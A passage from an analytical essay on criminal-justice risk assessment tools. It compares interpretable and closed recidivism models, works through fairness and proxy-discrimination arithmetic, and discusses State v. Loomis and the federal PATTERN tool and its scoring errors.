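| RiskSLIM points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | No scores available |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best readable models predict about as well as the best closed ones. The table supports this for the Explainable Boosting Machine. In Broward, the best models in the unreadable group were two plain linear models, which Wang and colleagues put there because they might have too many terms. The more complicated models, random forests and boosted trees, scored 0.658 and 0.655, slightly below the Explainable Boosting Machine.

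The evidence is weaker for points tables small enough to fit on a card. RiskSLIM, which produces such tables, did slightly worse than COMPAS in Broward and the PSA in Kentucky. The Broward difference means little, since results there varied by about 0.02 between test samples. In Kentucky, where results varied by less than 0.005, the gap between RiskSLIM and the best closed model is real.

COMPAS may also be stronger than it looks here. Wang and colleagues could use only 1,954 of the 11,757 people, because they also had to be able to calculate a PSA score for each person. Flores and colleagues had found an AUC of about 0.70 for COMPAS in a larger Broward sample.

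The two RiskSLIM tables for general reoffending show how much a card leaves out:

| Broward County | Points | Kentucky | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under | 1 | Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanour charges | 1 | Three or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 | Five or more prior arrests | 1 |

In both places, the probability of reoffending is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)), which gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. The Kentucky table uses only the number of arrests that ended in a conviction, grouped into four bands, so it gives a 20-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same record the same risk.

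The tables also predict less accurately outside the region they were trained on. In Broward, a RiskSLIM model trained on Kentucky data had an AUC of 0.568, compared with 0.622 for one trained locally on the same inputs. In Kentucky, the AUC fell from 0.704 with a local model to 0.649 with one trained on Broward data. The more flexible models lost accuracy too. Wang and colleagues point to age as one cause. The chance of reoffending was highest in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky, but between 18 and 29 in Broward. They recommend that each place build its own model and update it regularly, whereas agencies often use one tool across many states for years. Short tables make a regional mismatch easier to spot, because a reader in Broward can quickly see that the Kentucky table ignores age.

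These tables may also fall short of "optimal". Because RiskSLIM was slow, Wang and colleagues first used an ordinary regression to shortlist conditions, usually 12 to 20, and ran the full search on those. They also accepted a table once the software had shown that it was within 5% of the best possible result. A longer search might have found a better table, though adding more conditions had stopped improving the results.

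### Fairness by race and sex in Kentucky

Wang and colleagues tested fairness only on the Kentucky data, because splitting the Broward data by race or sex and then by score or outcome left groups too small to give reliable results. The Kentucky data had no COMPAS scores, so the study can't show whether the interpretable models are fairer than COMPAS.

The tests covered calibration, differences in average score, and the AUC within each group. The average scores correspond to the other two conditions in the impossibility result of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The results for general reoffending within two years were:

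| | PSA (0 to 13 points) | Explainable Boosting Machine | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score, Black and white, did not reoffend | 0.79 points | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gap in average score, Black and white, reoffended | 0.61 points | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gap in average score, men and women, did not reoffend | 0.70 points | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gap in average score, men and women, reoffended | 0.84 points | 0.04 | 0.02 |
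| AUC, Black / white | 0.692 / 0.713 | 0.742 / 0.751 | 0.705 / 0.708 |
| AUC, women / men | 0.714 / 0.709 | 0.745 / 0.753 | 0.699 / 0.712 |

The two new models, RiskSLIM and the Explainable Boosting Machine, were roughly calibrated by race and by sex. The PSA was too, except at its highest scores, which few people receive. Wang and colleagues allowed gaps in average score of up to 0.03 for the new models, which give probabilities, and 0.4 points for the PSA. By that standard, the PSA failed all four comparisons, the Explainable Boosting Machine failed one and RiskSLIM passed them all.

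The comparison of average scores favors the new models because the two scales aren't equivalent. In a state where only 20% of people reoffend, a model's probabilities may all be fairly close together, which would make the gaps between groups small too. A model that gave everyone a 20% risk would have no gap, but it would be useless. Dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores would have been a better test. The figures are good evidence that the two new models treat Black and white defendants similarly, but only weak evidence that they do so better than the PSA.

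Only 3.4% of people in the Kentucky data reoffended violently within two years. For this outcome, the Explainable Boosting Machine was not calibrated by race or sex, while the much cruder RiskSLIM table roughly was. All these conclusions leave out people recorded as neither Black nor white, about 2.5% of the sample, and every model would have failed if Wang and colleagues had included them.

Tests for racial bias were also easy to pass in Kentucky. The base rates of recidivism for Black and white people there differ by less than three percentage points, so the arithmetic that forced a large gap in ProPublica's Broward County figures has little effect.

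### One table, two populations

As with the earlier rule about three or more arrests, the Broward table's error rates depend on the population. Suppose a court labels anyone with two or three points high risk. Suppose also that the table's probabilities are exactly right for everyone, so that 12% of people with no points reoffend, 27% with one, 50% with two and 73% with three. The court uses the table on two invented populations of 1,000 people each. Most people in population P are older or have little recent trouble with the police, and most in population Q are young with recent charges.

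| Points | People in P | Of whom reoffend | People in Q | Of whom reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 48 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 | 300 | 81 | 200 | 54 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 | 73 | 400 | 292 |
| Total | 1,000 | 302 | 1,000 | 508 |

In P, 698 people don't reoffend, and 127 of them have two or three points. In Q, 492 people don't reoffend, and 258 of them have two or three points. The error rates are therefore:

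| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 127/698 = 18% | 258/492 = 52% |
| False negative rate | 129/302 = 43% | 66/508 = 13% |
| Positive predictive value | 173/300 = 58% | 442/700 = 63% |

Someone in Q who won't reoffend is nearly three times as likely to get the high-risk label as someone in P who won't, even though the table, the cut-off and the meaning of each score are the same in both populations. If P and Q were two racial groups in one county, this would be the kind of disparity ProPublica reported. The table alone isn't enough to predict it, because it doesn't show how many people in each population have each score.

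Knowing the base rates as well would not be enough to determine the error rates. Suppose that in a third population, 860 people have one point and 140 have two. About 302 of them reoffend, as in P. But only 70 of the 698 who don't reoffend are labeled high-risk, a false positive rate of 10%, and the false negative rate is 77%.

### A theorem against simple models

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) warn that simplifying a model can itself harm a disadvantaged group. They write about admitting applicants and mention release on bail as one case, so this section describes their argument in terms of deciding whom to release.

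There are two groups, A (advantaged) and D (disadvantaged). Each person has a profile x, which is the full set of relevant facts about them, and a true chance f(x) of staying out of trouble. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Group membership makes no difference once the profile is known, so a member of A and a member of D with the same profile have the same f(x).
- Better profiles are relatively more common in group A. If μ(x, A) is the share of the population that is in group A and has profile x, then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′).
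- No two different sets of people have the same average chance by coincidence.
- A simplified model sorts people into pools and gives everyone in a pool that pool's true average.

The court releases people in order of their scores until it reaches a fixed number. "Efficiency" is the average chance of success among those released, and "equity" is the share of them who belong to group D. This idea of fairness differs from equal error rates and calibration.

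Suppose 800 people have the same number of points on a table that ignores employment. Of those with steady work, 90% do not reoffend, compared with 60% of those without it. These rates are the same in both groups that the audit compares.

| | With steady work | Without steady work | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 100 | 82.5% |
| Group D | 100 | 300 | 67.5% |
| Everyone | 400 | 400 | 75% |

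If the court knew who had steady work, it would learn nothing more from a person's group. The points table leaves out steady work, which makes group membership informative. A member of A has an 82.5% chance of success and a member of D has 67.5%, so an official who cares only about accuracy has a reason to look at group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, whenever a model ignores group membership and pools people whose true chances differ, splitting the pools by group raises efficiency and lowers equity.

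Some evidence of this comes from outside the courts. Some American localities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, to help people who had them. In a large field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such bans. One explanation is that employers who could no longer ask about records used race to guess whether an applicant had one.

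Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other theorem says that every simple model can be improved on both counts at once. There is always a more complicated ranking that is at least as efficient and as equitable however many people the court releases, and strictly better on both counts for some number. If the court in the example can release 400 of the 800, it could rank them in several ways:

| Ranking | Success among those released | Share from group D |
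|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal, chosen at random | 75% | 50% |
| Group A first | 82.5% | 0% |
| People with steady work first | 90% | 25% |
| Group D members with steady work first, then everyone else at random | 77% | 57% |

The last ranking beats the simple one on both measures, as the theorem guarantees. It separates out the members of D who are better than their pool's average, which a table that leaves out work cannot do.

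But using the information about work for everybody, the obvious alternative to the simple table, cuts group D's share of releases from 50% to 25%. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example, ranking people by their true chances is also less equitable than the simple model at some release rates. To gain on both measures here, the court has to rank a member of D with steady work above a member of A with the same profile. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the groups need not be ones the law protects, and could be based on a disadvantaged district, for example. When the groups are racial, American law restricts this kind of treatment, so a court probably couldn't use the improvement.

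The theorem about improvement also depends less on disadvantage than it appears to. For a table that ignores group membership, the proof works by taking some of group D's best people out of a mixed pool and ranking them first. Doing the same with group A's best people would raise efficiency and group A's share. So for such tables, the theorem mainly shows that a court gains flexibility when it may treat identical people differently. The theorem about the incentive to use group membership does depend on disadvantage, and it is more worrying for criminal justice.

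The theorems show that a loss exists but not how large it is. How much the loss matters depends on how much risk a simple model hides. If a complicated model predicts hardly any better than a simple one, the available data contain little that would separate the people in a pool, so using those data to refine the pools would change little. That seems to be the case for the Explainable Boosting Machine in Kentucky, whose AUC is 0.008 below the best closed model's. The gap is 0.051 for the RiskSLIM card, so its pools combine people whose risks could be separated using the data.

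Wang and colleagues' calibration results are a fairly direct test of this. If pooling had made race informative, Black and white people with the same number of points would reoffend at different rates. In Kentucky, the rates were close, so adding race to the card there would improve accuracy little, even though the card leaves out many facts. Those facts may differ little by race among people with the same arrest record, or their differences may cancel out.

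The Broward County data seem to fit the theorem a little better. Flores and colleagues found almost no racial difference in re-arrest among people with the same COMPAS score, but a gap of six percentage points among people labelled low risk. That label combines scores of 1 to 4, which may have made race informative about re-arrest if a larger share of the Black defendants in the group had scored 3 or 4.

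The CORELS list, with its rule for young men, may not be another example, because men may well have a higher risk of re-arrest than women even when every recorded fact is the same. In that case, even a long model would predict more accurately if it used sex. The assumption that group membership makes no difference when the recorded facts are the same can also fail for race, when the outcome is arrest and policing is uneven.

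Every model, readable or closed, pools people who differ in ways that nobody recorded. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that their results apply when a model is simplified because data is expensive to collect. A closed model that lacks information about someone's work therefore has the same problem as a points table that lacks it. The theorem is a good argument against dropping an informative input just to shorten the table, but a much weaker one for keeping a formula closed. SLIM drops such inputs when the penalty C in its formula is set too high.

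### When only some people get the readable part

A designer who wants the accuracy of a complicated model and the clarity of a short one can combine them. A hybrid interpretable model applies a few readable rules first and sends everyone they don't cover to a closed model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that an earlier team trained on the COMPAS data:

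1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

In this example, nobody under 24 gets a reason for their prediction. A 35-year-old with two prior crimes gets a prediction and a reason he could dispute in court, but a 22-year-old with the same record gets only a prediction.

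Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality as the difference between the largest and smallest shares of a group that the readable rules cover. If the rules covered 60% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The measure doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so a hybrid could have equal error rates across groups and still explain its predictions mostly for one group.

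Researchers tested four methods of building hybrid models on the COMPAS data and on two datasets about income and employment. For each method and dataset, they trained 10,010 models, mostly on resampled versions of the data, and kept those that were nearly as accurate as a reference model. The gaps between groups in the share of people covered by the rules were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people overall. This is as expected, since a model that sends everyone to the same part can't have a gap. In several settings the gap came close to 100 percentage points. With one of the methods on the COMPAS data, the rules generally covered fewer Black defendants than defendants of other races.

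For some defendants, whether they received an explanation was close to arbitrary. Among hybrid models of nearly equal accuracy, about half could apply a readable rule to a person while the rest sent the same person to the closed model. A defendant sent to the closed model in such a case can't get a good answer about why he in particular received no explanation.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues reduced the gap between groups by modifying two methods that, like CORELS, search exhaustively, so that they rejected any list whose gap exceeded five points in the training data. The gaps on new people fell substantially, while accuracy barely changed and the lists grew by few rules or none. Tightening the limit for sex from 25 points to five also brought other measures closer together. In one method's models with the widest readable coverage, the average gap between men and women in the share of reoffenders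 correctly identified fell from about 0.25 to about 0.18. The limit did not reduce arbitrariness, because it controls how many people in each group get a reason but not which ones.

For recidivism, though, the closed part may not be worth having. Angelino and colleagues found that a complete rule list predicted as well as a random forest on the same Broward records. A court that used the list alone would give every defendant a reason and would probably lose little accuracy.

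## State v. Loomis: sex inside the formula

The simplest structural check on a formula is whether it contains a protected attribute. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016), Loomis challenged his sentence partly because COMPAS took his sex into account. The formula was secret, so neither side could show how COMPAS used sex.

### What the court decided about secrecy

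Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. All three of his COMPAS risk scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

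Loomis argued that the court's use of COMPAS had denied him due process. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they were based partly on his sex. His lawyer put the argument about sex first in the opening brief (Rosenberg, 2015).

On secrecy, the court said that Loomis could check what went into the score. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to correct them or to argue that the score was wrong. This argument is weak because a defendant who notices that the 12 should be a 10 can't tell whether the mistake changed his score. Even if all the answers are right, he can't object that the formula gives one of them too much weight. A published points table would let him do both.

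Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court turned it down.

The court let judges consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

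- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
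- Northpointe developed it for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

ProPublica had published its findings about seven weeks earlier, and the judgment cites them. None of the warnings mentions sex.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the warnings are unlikely to make judges sceptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate these tools and tend to anchor on the scores they see. Loomis's judge had seen the report's warning and cited the scores anyway. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the court accepted this. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

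### Two uses of sex with opposite effects

Loomis contended that COMPAS counted sex as a risk factor. The state replied that Wisconsin gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a reference group of their own sex. The court did not decide which account was right, but it held that using sex "promotes accuracy" and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

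Including sex in the formula and ranking people against their own sex can push scores in opposite directions. If the formula adds points for being male, a man scores higher than a woman with the same record. Ranking within each sex can instead give a woman a higher score than a man with the same raw score, because women generally have lower raw scores. For example, a raw score higher than those of 65% of men and 85% of women becomes a 7 on a 10-point scale for a man and a 9 for a woman.

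If the state was right, and men's raw scores do run higher, using sex probably lowered Loomis's score. It would also have made the scores harder to compare, since the woman's 9 and the man's 7 come from identical raw scores. The court's argument about accuracy fits Loomis's account of the formula better than the state's. Anyone with the formula could have quickly checked which account was correct.

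### What a formula blind to sex does to women

The argument about accuracy is strongest where men and women with the same record reoffend at different rates. Take 1,000 invented defendants with one of two records:

| Record | Men | Of whom reoffend | Women | Of whom reoffend | Risk if the formula ignores sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 270/500 = 54% |
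| Shorter | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 180/500 = 36% |

The formula that ignores sex predicts a risk of 54% for women with the longer record, 24 percentage points above their actual risk of 30%. A court that detains everyone with a predicted risk above 50% therefore detains these women, while it releases men with the shorter record, whose actual risk is 40%. If the court knew the separate rates for men and women, it could release the 100 women and detain 75 of those men instead. It would then detain 25 fewer people but still an average of 270 reoffenders.

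In Broward County, women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) plots reoffending against the score, which did not take sex into account there. Among people with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the two-point difference persisted across the scale. This agrees with the regression by Flores and colleagues on the same county's records.

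Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Wisconsin as a state that uses sex-specific tools to correct the overstatement of women's risk. Whether the tools do correct it depends on whether sex enters the formula or only determines the comparison group, which the court left open. Comparing women only with other women would not remove the overstatement, and could make it worse if judges read a score of 7 as the same risk for men and women.

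Adding one term for sex may not be enough either, because it changes every woman's total by the same amount. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that models trained on men and women together may misjudge women if the inputs omit factors such as coercion by a partner. A designer can instead fit separate models for men and women, as the US federal prison system does with its tool, PATTERN.

Taking sex into account in risk classification doesn't always favour women. Oregon assigns people convicted of sex offences to notification levels, mainly from a risk score. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reports that a woman with a prostitution-related arrest, charge or conviction can't be placed in the lowest level. It raises the question of whether this rule reflects a real difference in risk or social stigma. The rule's text shows that it treats women differently,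 but judging whether it should would require data on reoffending.

### When race is absent but other inputs carry it

A formula can also pass the structural check and still treat people much as it would if it used the attribute, because proxies carry the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call this a "redundant encoding". Several inputs together can also reveal group membership when none does so alone.

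*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that the structural check can give opposite answers for two models that make the same decisions. It uses a German credit dataset in which all the single applicants who want a car loan are men. Suppose one model approves applicants who are single, want a car loan and are male, and another approves applicants who are single and want a car loan. The check flags the first model, because changing an approved man's recorded sex would change his result, but passes the second. Yet both models approve the same people in the data, because it includes no single women who want a car loan.

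Their remedy is to treat a reason for a decision as discriminatory if it can apply only to members of one group. That works for the credit example, but people of every race can have prior arrests. Tests for ordinary proxies like arrest counts have to measure how strongly the proxy is linked to group membership.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks for the single value, or range of values, of an input that reveals most about group membership. An overall correlation can miss a small pocket, such as one postcode in which nearly everyone belongs to one group. The test flags an input if the group's share in any such pocket reaches

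T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data and B is how strong the evidence must be. If the group makes up 20% of defendants and B is 9, T is 1.8/2.6, or 69%. The threshold changes with the group's size because a fixed one would rarely protect small groups. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, requiring a 95% share would demand evidence about 32 times as strong as for a group that makes up half.

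Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, tests one input at a time and leaves the choice of B to the user. The test also doesn't account for what the input predicts, so it can flag a useful predictor as readily as a useless one. Sharma keeps a flagged input but adjusts each person's value with a correction learned from the other inputs. This preserves some of the predictive value but makes a readable model harder to check, because a defendant can't compare a count of prior arrests with his record once a neural network has adjusted it.

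### Comparing coefficients with and without the attribute

The coefficient-shift test asks whether an input's weight depends on its link with the protected attribute. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, write it as two regressions:

without the attribute: outcome = μ + φ × input + other inputs
with the attribute: outcome = μ′ + φ′ × input + κ × group + other inputs

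The shift in the input's weight is φ − φ′. If adding group membership to the regression lowers that weight, the original weight included some of the group's effect.

Suppose the input is whether a defendant moved home in the past year, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Moved | Of whom reoffend | Did not move | Of whom reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 270 (45%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
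| Group B | 200 | 50 (25%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 320 (40%) | 1,200 | 320 (26.7%) |

Without group in the regression, moving adds 13.3 percentage points of risk. With group included, it adds 5, which is the difference within each group. The weight falls by 62.5% because most of it came from people who moved being more likely to belong to group A. Yang and Dobbie's preferred repair would keep the 5-point weight and enter the same group for everyone when calculating scores.

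*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the weight disappears completely. A bank predicts loan defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they have. Once the bank adds marital status, neither of the first two inputs predicts anything.

A large shift is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the input works only as a stand-in for race. Suppose drug problems are missing from the data, are more common in group A, and lead people both to move and to reoffend. The group term would then pick up some of the effect of drug problems, and the weight on moving would fall. An auditor couldn't tell from the shift whether moving had been standing in for race or for drug problems. If police watch group A more closely, the group term will reflect that too.

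An input whose weight doesn't shift isn't necessarily fair either. Suppose moving home adds 20 points of risk in both groups, and people in the two groups reoffend equally often once moving is taken into account. The weight won't shift, but group A's average score will be 8 points higher if 60% of its members moved, compared with 20% of group B's. Whether that is fair depends on whether a court should count moving at all.

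If an auditor uses regression to predict a published points table's scores from all of its inputs, adding race changes nothing, because the inputs already explain the scores perfectly. Every such table would pass this test, even one full of proxies for race. The regression has to predict what people later did instead.

Huang and Hooker had only prices to work with when they tested 34 car insurers in Illinois. For each insurer, they ran one regression with a variable for whether most of a postcode's residents were not white and one without it, then checked whether the weight on the postcode's average claims cost changed. The usual formula for the standard error treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. With that formula, none of the 34 changes was statistically significant. With a corrected formula, the standard errors were 92% smaller on average and all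 34 changes were significant. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose change was above 10%, a threshold they describe as a judgment.

The correction shows that bad statistics alone can cause an audit to miss a proxy. But the regressions had only two inputs besides race, so factors that the insurers legitimately use could explain some of the shifts. An audit that had to guess people's race would also have the error that Xin and colleagues measured.

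### Whether to use the attribute

One can argue against using sex without disputing the statistics. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state had offered figures on young people's drinking, but the Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups override equal protection. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) quotes that case's standard that a classification by sex must be substantially related to an important government objective.

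Loomis brought no equal protection claim, however, so the Wisconsin court didn't apply that standard. It held that due process permits using sex in the formula, but left open the harder question of whether equal protection does.

The table of longer and shorter records illustrates the objection. Under the more accurate rule, 75 men go to jail because of their sex, while women with longer records go home. In this example, greater accuracy benefits women at the expense of men, although the Wisconsin court said that accuracy benefits defendants.

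Corbett-Davies and Goel think ignoring sex is the greater wrong. In their view, a court that knows women's scores are too high and uses them anyway is discriminating against women, whether or not it means to. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they help, and apply the same cut-off to everyone. In the later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that rules limiting the influence of protected attributes typically lead to policies worse than an available alternative on every goal at stake.

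This is a persuasive argument for including sex, because the difference in violent offending between men and women is large and long established. The argument is much weaker for race, because a model that uses race to predict arrests more accurately will also reproduce any racial bias in policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and say it has no easy solution. Flores and colleagues also found that race added almost nothing to the COMPAS score as a predictor of re-arrest in Broward.

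Some people want to use race for a different purpose, to equalise error rates. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, proposes sentencing algorithms modelled on affirmative action in universities. He estimates that equal false positive rates would have kept about 384 Black defendants in ProPublica's data from being wrongly labelled higher risk. But, as set out earlier, the same label would then mean different things for Black and white defendants. The legal model for his proposal has also weakened. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, and added that what the Constitution forbids directly "cannot be done indirectly".

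Fagan explains that, despite that sentence, decision-makers may generally still use neutral factors that correlate with race, provided they don't choose them in order to discriminate. An auditor can't tell from a formula why its designer chose an input. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes removing proxies as a popular approach, but Yang and Dobbie concluded that removing every proxy would leave little to predict with.

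Fagan proposes comparing models instead. If two predict equally well, the decision-maker should use the one whose inputs depend less, in total, on their link with the protected attribute. Where the fairer model is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could cap proxy power. This approach suits recidivism prediction, where many models are about equally accurate. Fagan would leave the search for a better model to the people challenging the old one, as long as they can get data to test it. Loomis could not have run such a search, because he had only his own scores and answers.

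## PATTERN: a public formula that still predicts unevenly

Prisoners in US federal custody can check much more about their risk scores than Loomis could. The scores come from PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Federal Bureau of Prisons began using in January 2020. Its point values are public, and the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to test the scores every year and compare reoffending among similarly rated prisoners of different demographic groups.

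PATTERN gives each prisoner two scores. The general score predicts any arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. The violence score predicts an arrest for a violent offence in the same period. Men and women have separate points tables for each score. Cut-offs turn each total into a category of minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the higher of the two becomes the prisoner's overall category.

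The category affects how soon a prisoner can leave. The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), by the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, sets out the rule. Prisoners whose offences don't disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes and activities. Those rated minimum or low risk earn another 5 days if their risk hasn't gone up over two consecutive assessments, so 360 days of programmes earns them 180 days of credit instead of 120. The credits count towards an earlier move to prerelease custody or supervised release, but a medium or high rating can stop a prisoner from using them. Between 2020 and January 2024, 44,673 people left federal prisons under the Act, according to figures cited in Bhati's *First Step Act* (2024).

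### Scoring one prisoner

These are some of the points in version 1.3, which the department adopted in April 2022:

| Fact about the prisoner | Men, general | Men, violence | Women, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 26 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| Aged 26 to 29 | 28 | 16 | 24 |
| Aged 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 | 18 |
| Aged 51 to 60 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 to 9 criminal history points | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| 13 or more criminal history points | 40 | 15 | 40 |
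| Current offence is violent | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| One incident report for breaking prison rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High school diploma or equivalent | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Completed residential drug treatment | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| No need for drug treatment | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Completed 2 or 3 programmes | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Completed 11 or more programmes | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| *Range for low risk* | *6 to 39* | *8 to 24* | *8 to 38* |

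"Criminal history points" are a measure of a person's past record that federal courts use at sentencing.

A hypothetical 33-year-old man has 8 criminal history points. His offence was not violent, and he has no history of violence or escape. He has one minor incident report from two years ago, no diploma, an untreated drug problem and no completed programmes. His general score is 21 + 24 + 1 = 46, which is medium risk (40 to 54). His violence score is 12 + 9 + 1 = 22, which is low. The medium rating counts, so he doesn't get the extra five days.

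Suppose he then earns a diploma, finishes residential drug treatment and completes two other programmes, all before he turns 41. His general score falls by 12 points to 34 and his violence score falls to 16, so both are now low.

### What a reader can learn from the points

Age and criminal history account for up to 75 of the 109 possible points in the men's general score. A 52-year-old with the same record as the invented prisoner would start at 32 and be low risk without taking any courses. A 25-year-old with that record would start at 60. If he earned a diploma, finished drug treatment and completed the maximum number of programmes and work courses that count, he would lose 20 points and end at 40, which is still medium risk. When he turned 26, he would lose another 7 points and become low risk.

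The public formula therefore shows that good conduct and study lower a man's score, but that some young men can't reach the low category by studying. Among men released in the year to September 2019 who had at least two assessments, the general score fell by an average of 7.5 points between the first and the last, and ageing accounted for 2.4 of those points. About 30% of the men moved to a lower category and 3% moved to a higher one. Men whose category fell reoffended less than men whose category stayed the same (35.5% compared with 47.4%), but this doesn't show that the programmes caused the difference, because people who finish courses may already be less likely to reoffend.

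Readers can also dispute how the formula assigns points. A man who completes residential drug treatment gets −4, while a man who never needed treatment gets −6, so completing treatment can't fully make up for having needed it. Some programmes that earn credits don't affect the score, because the developers had no data on them.

Rounding also inflated some of the points. The developers multiplied each coefficient from their statistical model by 100 and rounded to whole numbers, rounding up any that would otherwise have become zero. In the men's violence table, the coefficient for the number of incident reports was 0.001, or a tenth of a point per step, but the table gives a full point. The effect on anyone's total is small, and a reader would need both the coefficients and the points to notice it.

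Proxies for race are harder to judge. After a public consultation in 2019, the department dropped age at first arrest and voluntary surrender to begin the sentence, two inputs that people believed were widening racial disparities. It kept criminal history. Among men, the data support the suspicion that this input raises Black prisoners' scores, since 12% of Black men were in the lowest criminal history band, compared with 33% of white men. Among women, the difference was reversed, with 48% of Black women and 38% of white women in the lowest band. The points alone could not have revealed this, because both general tables use the same range of 0 to 40 for criminal history.

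### Errors in a formula that everyone could read

The version that the bureau began using in January 2020 had mistakes. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, compared the points with the developers' data and code. Two inputs had the wrong points, one of them in two of the four tables. In the women's violence table, for example, the points for criminal history ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10. The department had also published the wrong cut-off for minimum risk on the men's general score, 10 points instead of 8. The bureau copied these mistakes into its scoring forms, and they put 1,745 people in the wrong category.

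Even a careful reader would probably have missed all of them, because points that rise in steps of four look as sensible as points that rise in steps of two. Only someone with the original analysis could know which was right.

The consultants found deeper problems in how the developers had prepared the data. The developers counted programmes as completed when people had only taken part in them, and counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme. They also used people's ages at release, whereas the bureau scores people by age at assessment. When the consultants corrected the data and fitted the model again, the points changed for 37 of the 60 possible inputs across the four tables.

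With the corrected points, 14,170 of about 130,700 prisoners would have been in a different category. *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (Johnson, 2022) appears to use this figure when it reports that "about 14,000" people were in the wrong categories. Of the 14,170 changes, 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium, which matters most for credits. Of those 5,478 people, 2,893 were rated medium or higher but would have been rated low under the corrected version. The Institute said that the errors had not affected anyone's credits because the pandemic had stopped most programmes, but the bureau was also using the ratings as one factor in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic.

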